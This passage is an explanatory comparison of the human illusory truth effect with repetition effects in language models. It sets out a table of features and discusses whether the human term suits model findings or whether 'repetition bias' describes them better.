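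### People and models compared

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of repeats | The first showing has the largest effect, and gains after the ninth are not significant | The effect usually levels off after a few copies, but the second can matter more than the first |
| Prior knowledge | Firm knowledge probably weakens the effect without removing it | Well-known facts weakened the effect in phi4, and some answers in small models resist any number of copies |
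| Source credibility | Signs of an unreliable speaker remove the effect on average, though repetition outweighed credibility in one experiment | Repeating one user's table shifted answers away from a government agency's by 30 points on average |
| Specificity to truth | Only truth ratings rose in the test with four scales | Only truth ratings rose in GPT-3, several ratings rose in Gemma and Qwen, and none rose in GPT-5-nano |
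| Delay | The effect can last at least a week but weakens with time | Text in the context window has an effect only while it remains there, while training has a lasting one |
| Prior truth rating | Doubtful statements gained more in one experiment and true statements in another | Doubtful statements gained more in GPT-3, Gemma, Qwen and Llama |

The human and model effects differ most clearly in the role of delay. Griffin and colleagues cite research in which a longer interval weakened the human effect. That effect depends on a memory of the statement, whereas a model processes the earlier copies again, in full, whenever it produces an answer. Experimenters could put more text between the copies and the question, but that would test the effect of distance rather than forgetting.

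Human experiments differ on how the effect of repetition depends on a statement's prior truth rating, so a model that matches one experiment may contradict another. People in Griffin and colleagues' experiment raised their ratings of doubtful statements most, as the models did. In Shechter and Klauer's experiment, repetition affected true statements more than plausible falsehoods, and obvious falsehoods least.

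### Whether the human term fits

Griffin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 is subject to the same illusory truth effect as people. The best argument for using the term is that it describes an outcome, a rise in perceived truth without new evidence, and leaves the cause open. Psychologists use it for people even though they still disagree about how much of the human effect comes from fluency. The shared name has also been useful because it led researchers to test models with methods that psychologists had already refined.

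Schuster and colleagues more cautiously describe their result as a possible "correlate" of the human effect, and write that models can learn human credibility preferences from text without having preferences themselves. Niu and colleagues reject any connection between contextual entrainment and human cognition. They chose the term to describe only a pattern in a model's output.

Caution about the term "illusory truth effect" is justified for most of the experiments on documents, because a model that names the capital appearing most often has not judged any statement to be true. The term also suggests remedies that may not work on models. Judging truth at first reading protects people for a time, but GPT-3's apparent protection may have come from copying its earlier rating. The term is fair when repetition raises truth ratings in a way that general familiarity doesn't explain, as in GPT-3.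 "Repetition bias" is more accurate for changed answers to questions about documents. The closest human parallel to those changes is probably the illusion of consensus, in which people weighing several reports fail to discount the copies.
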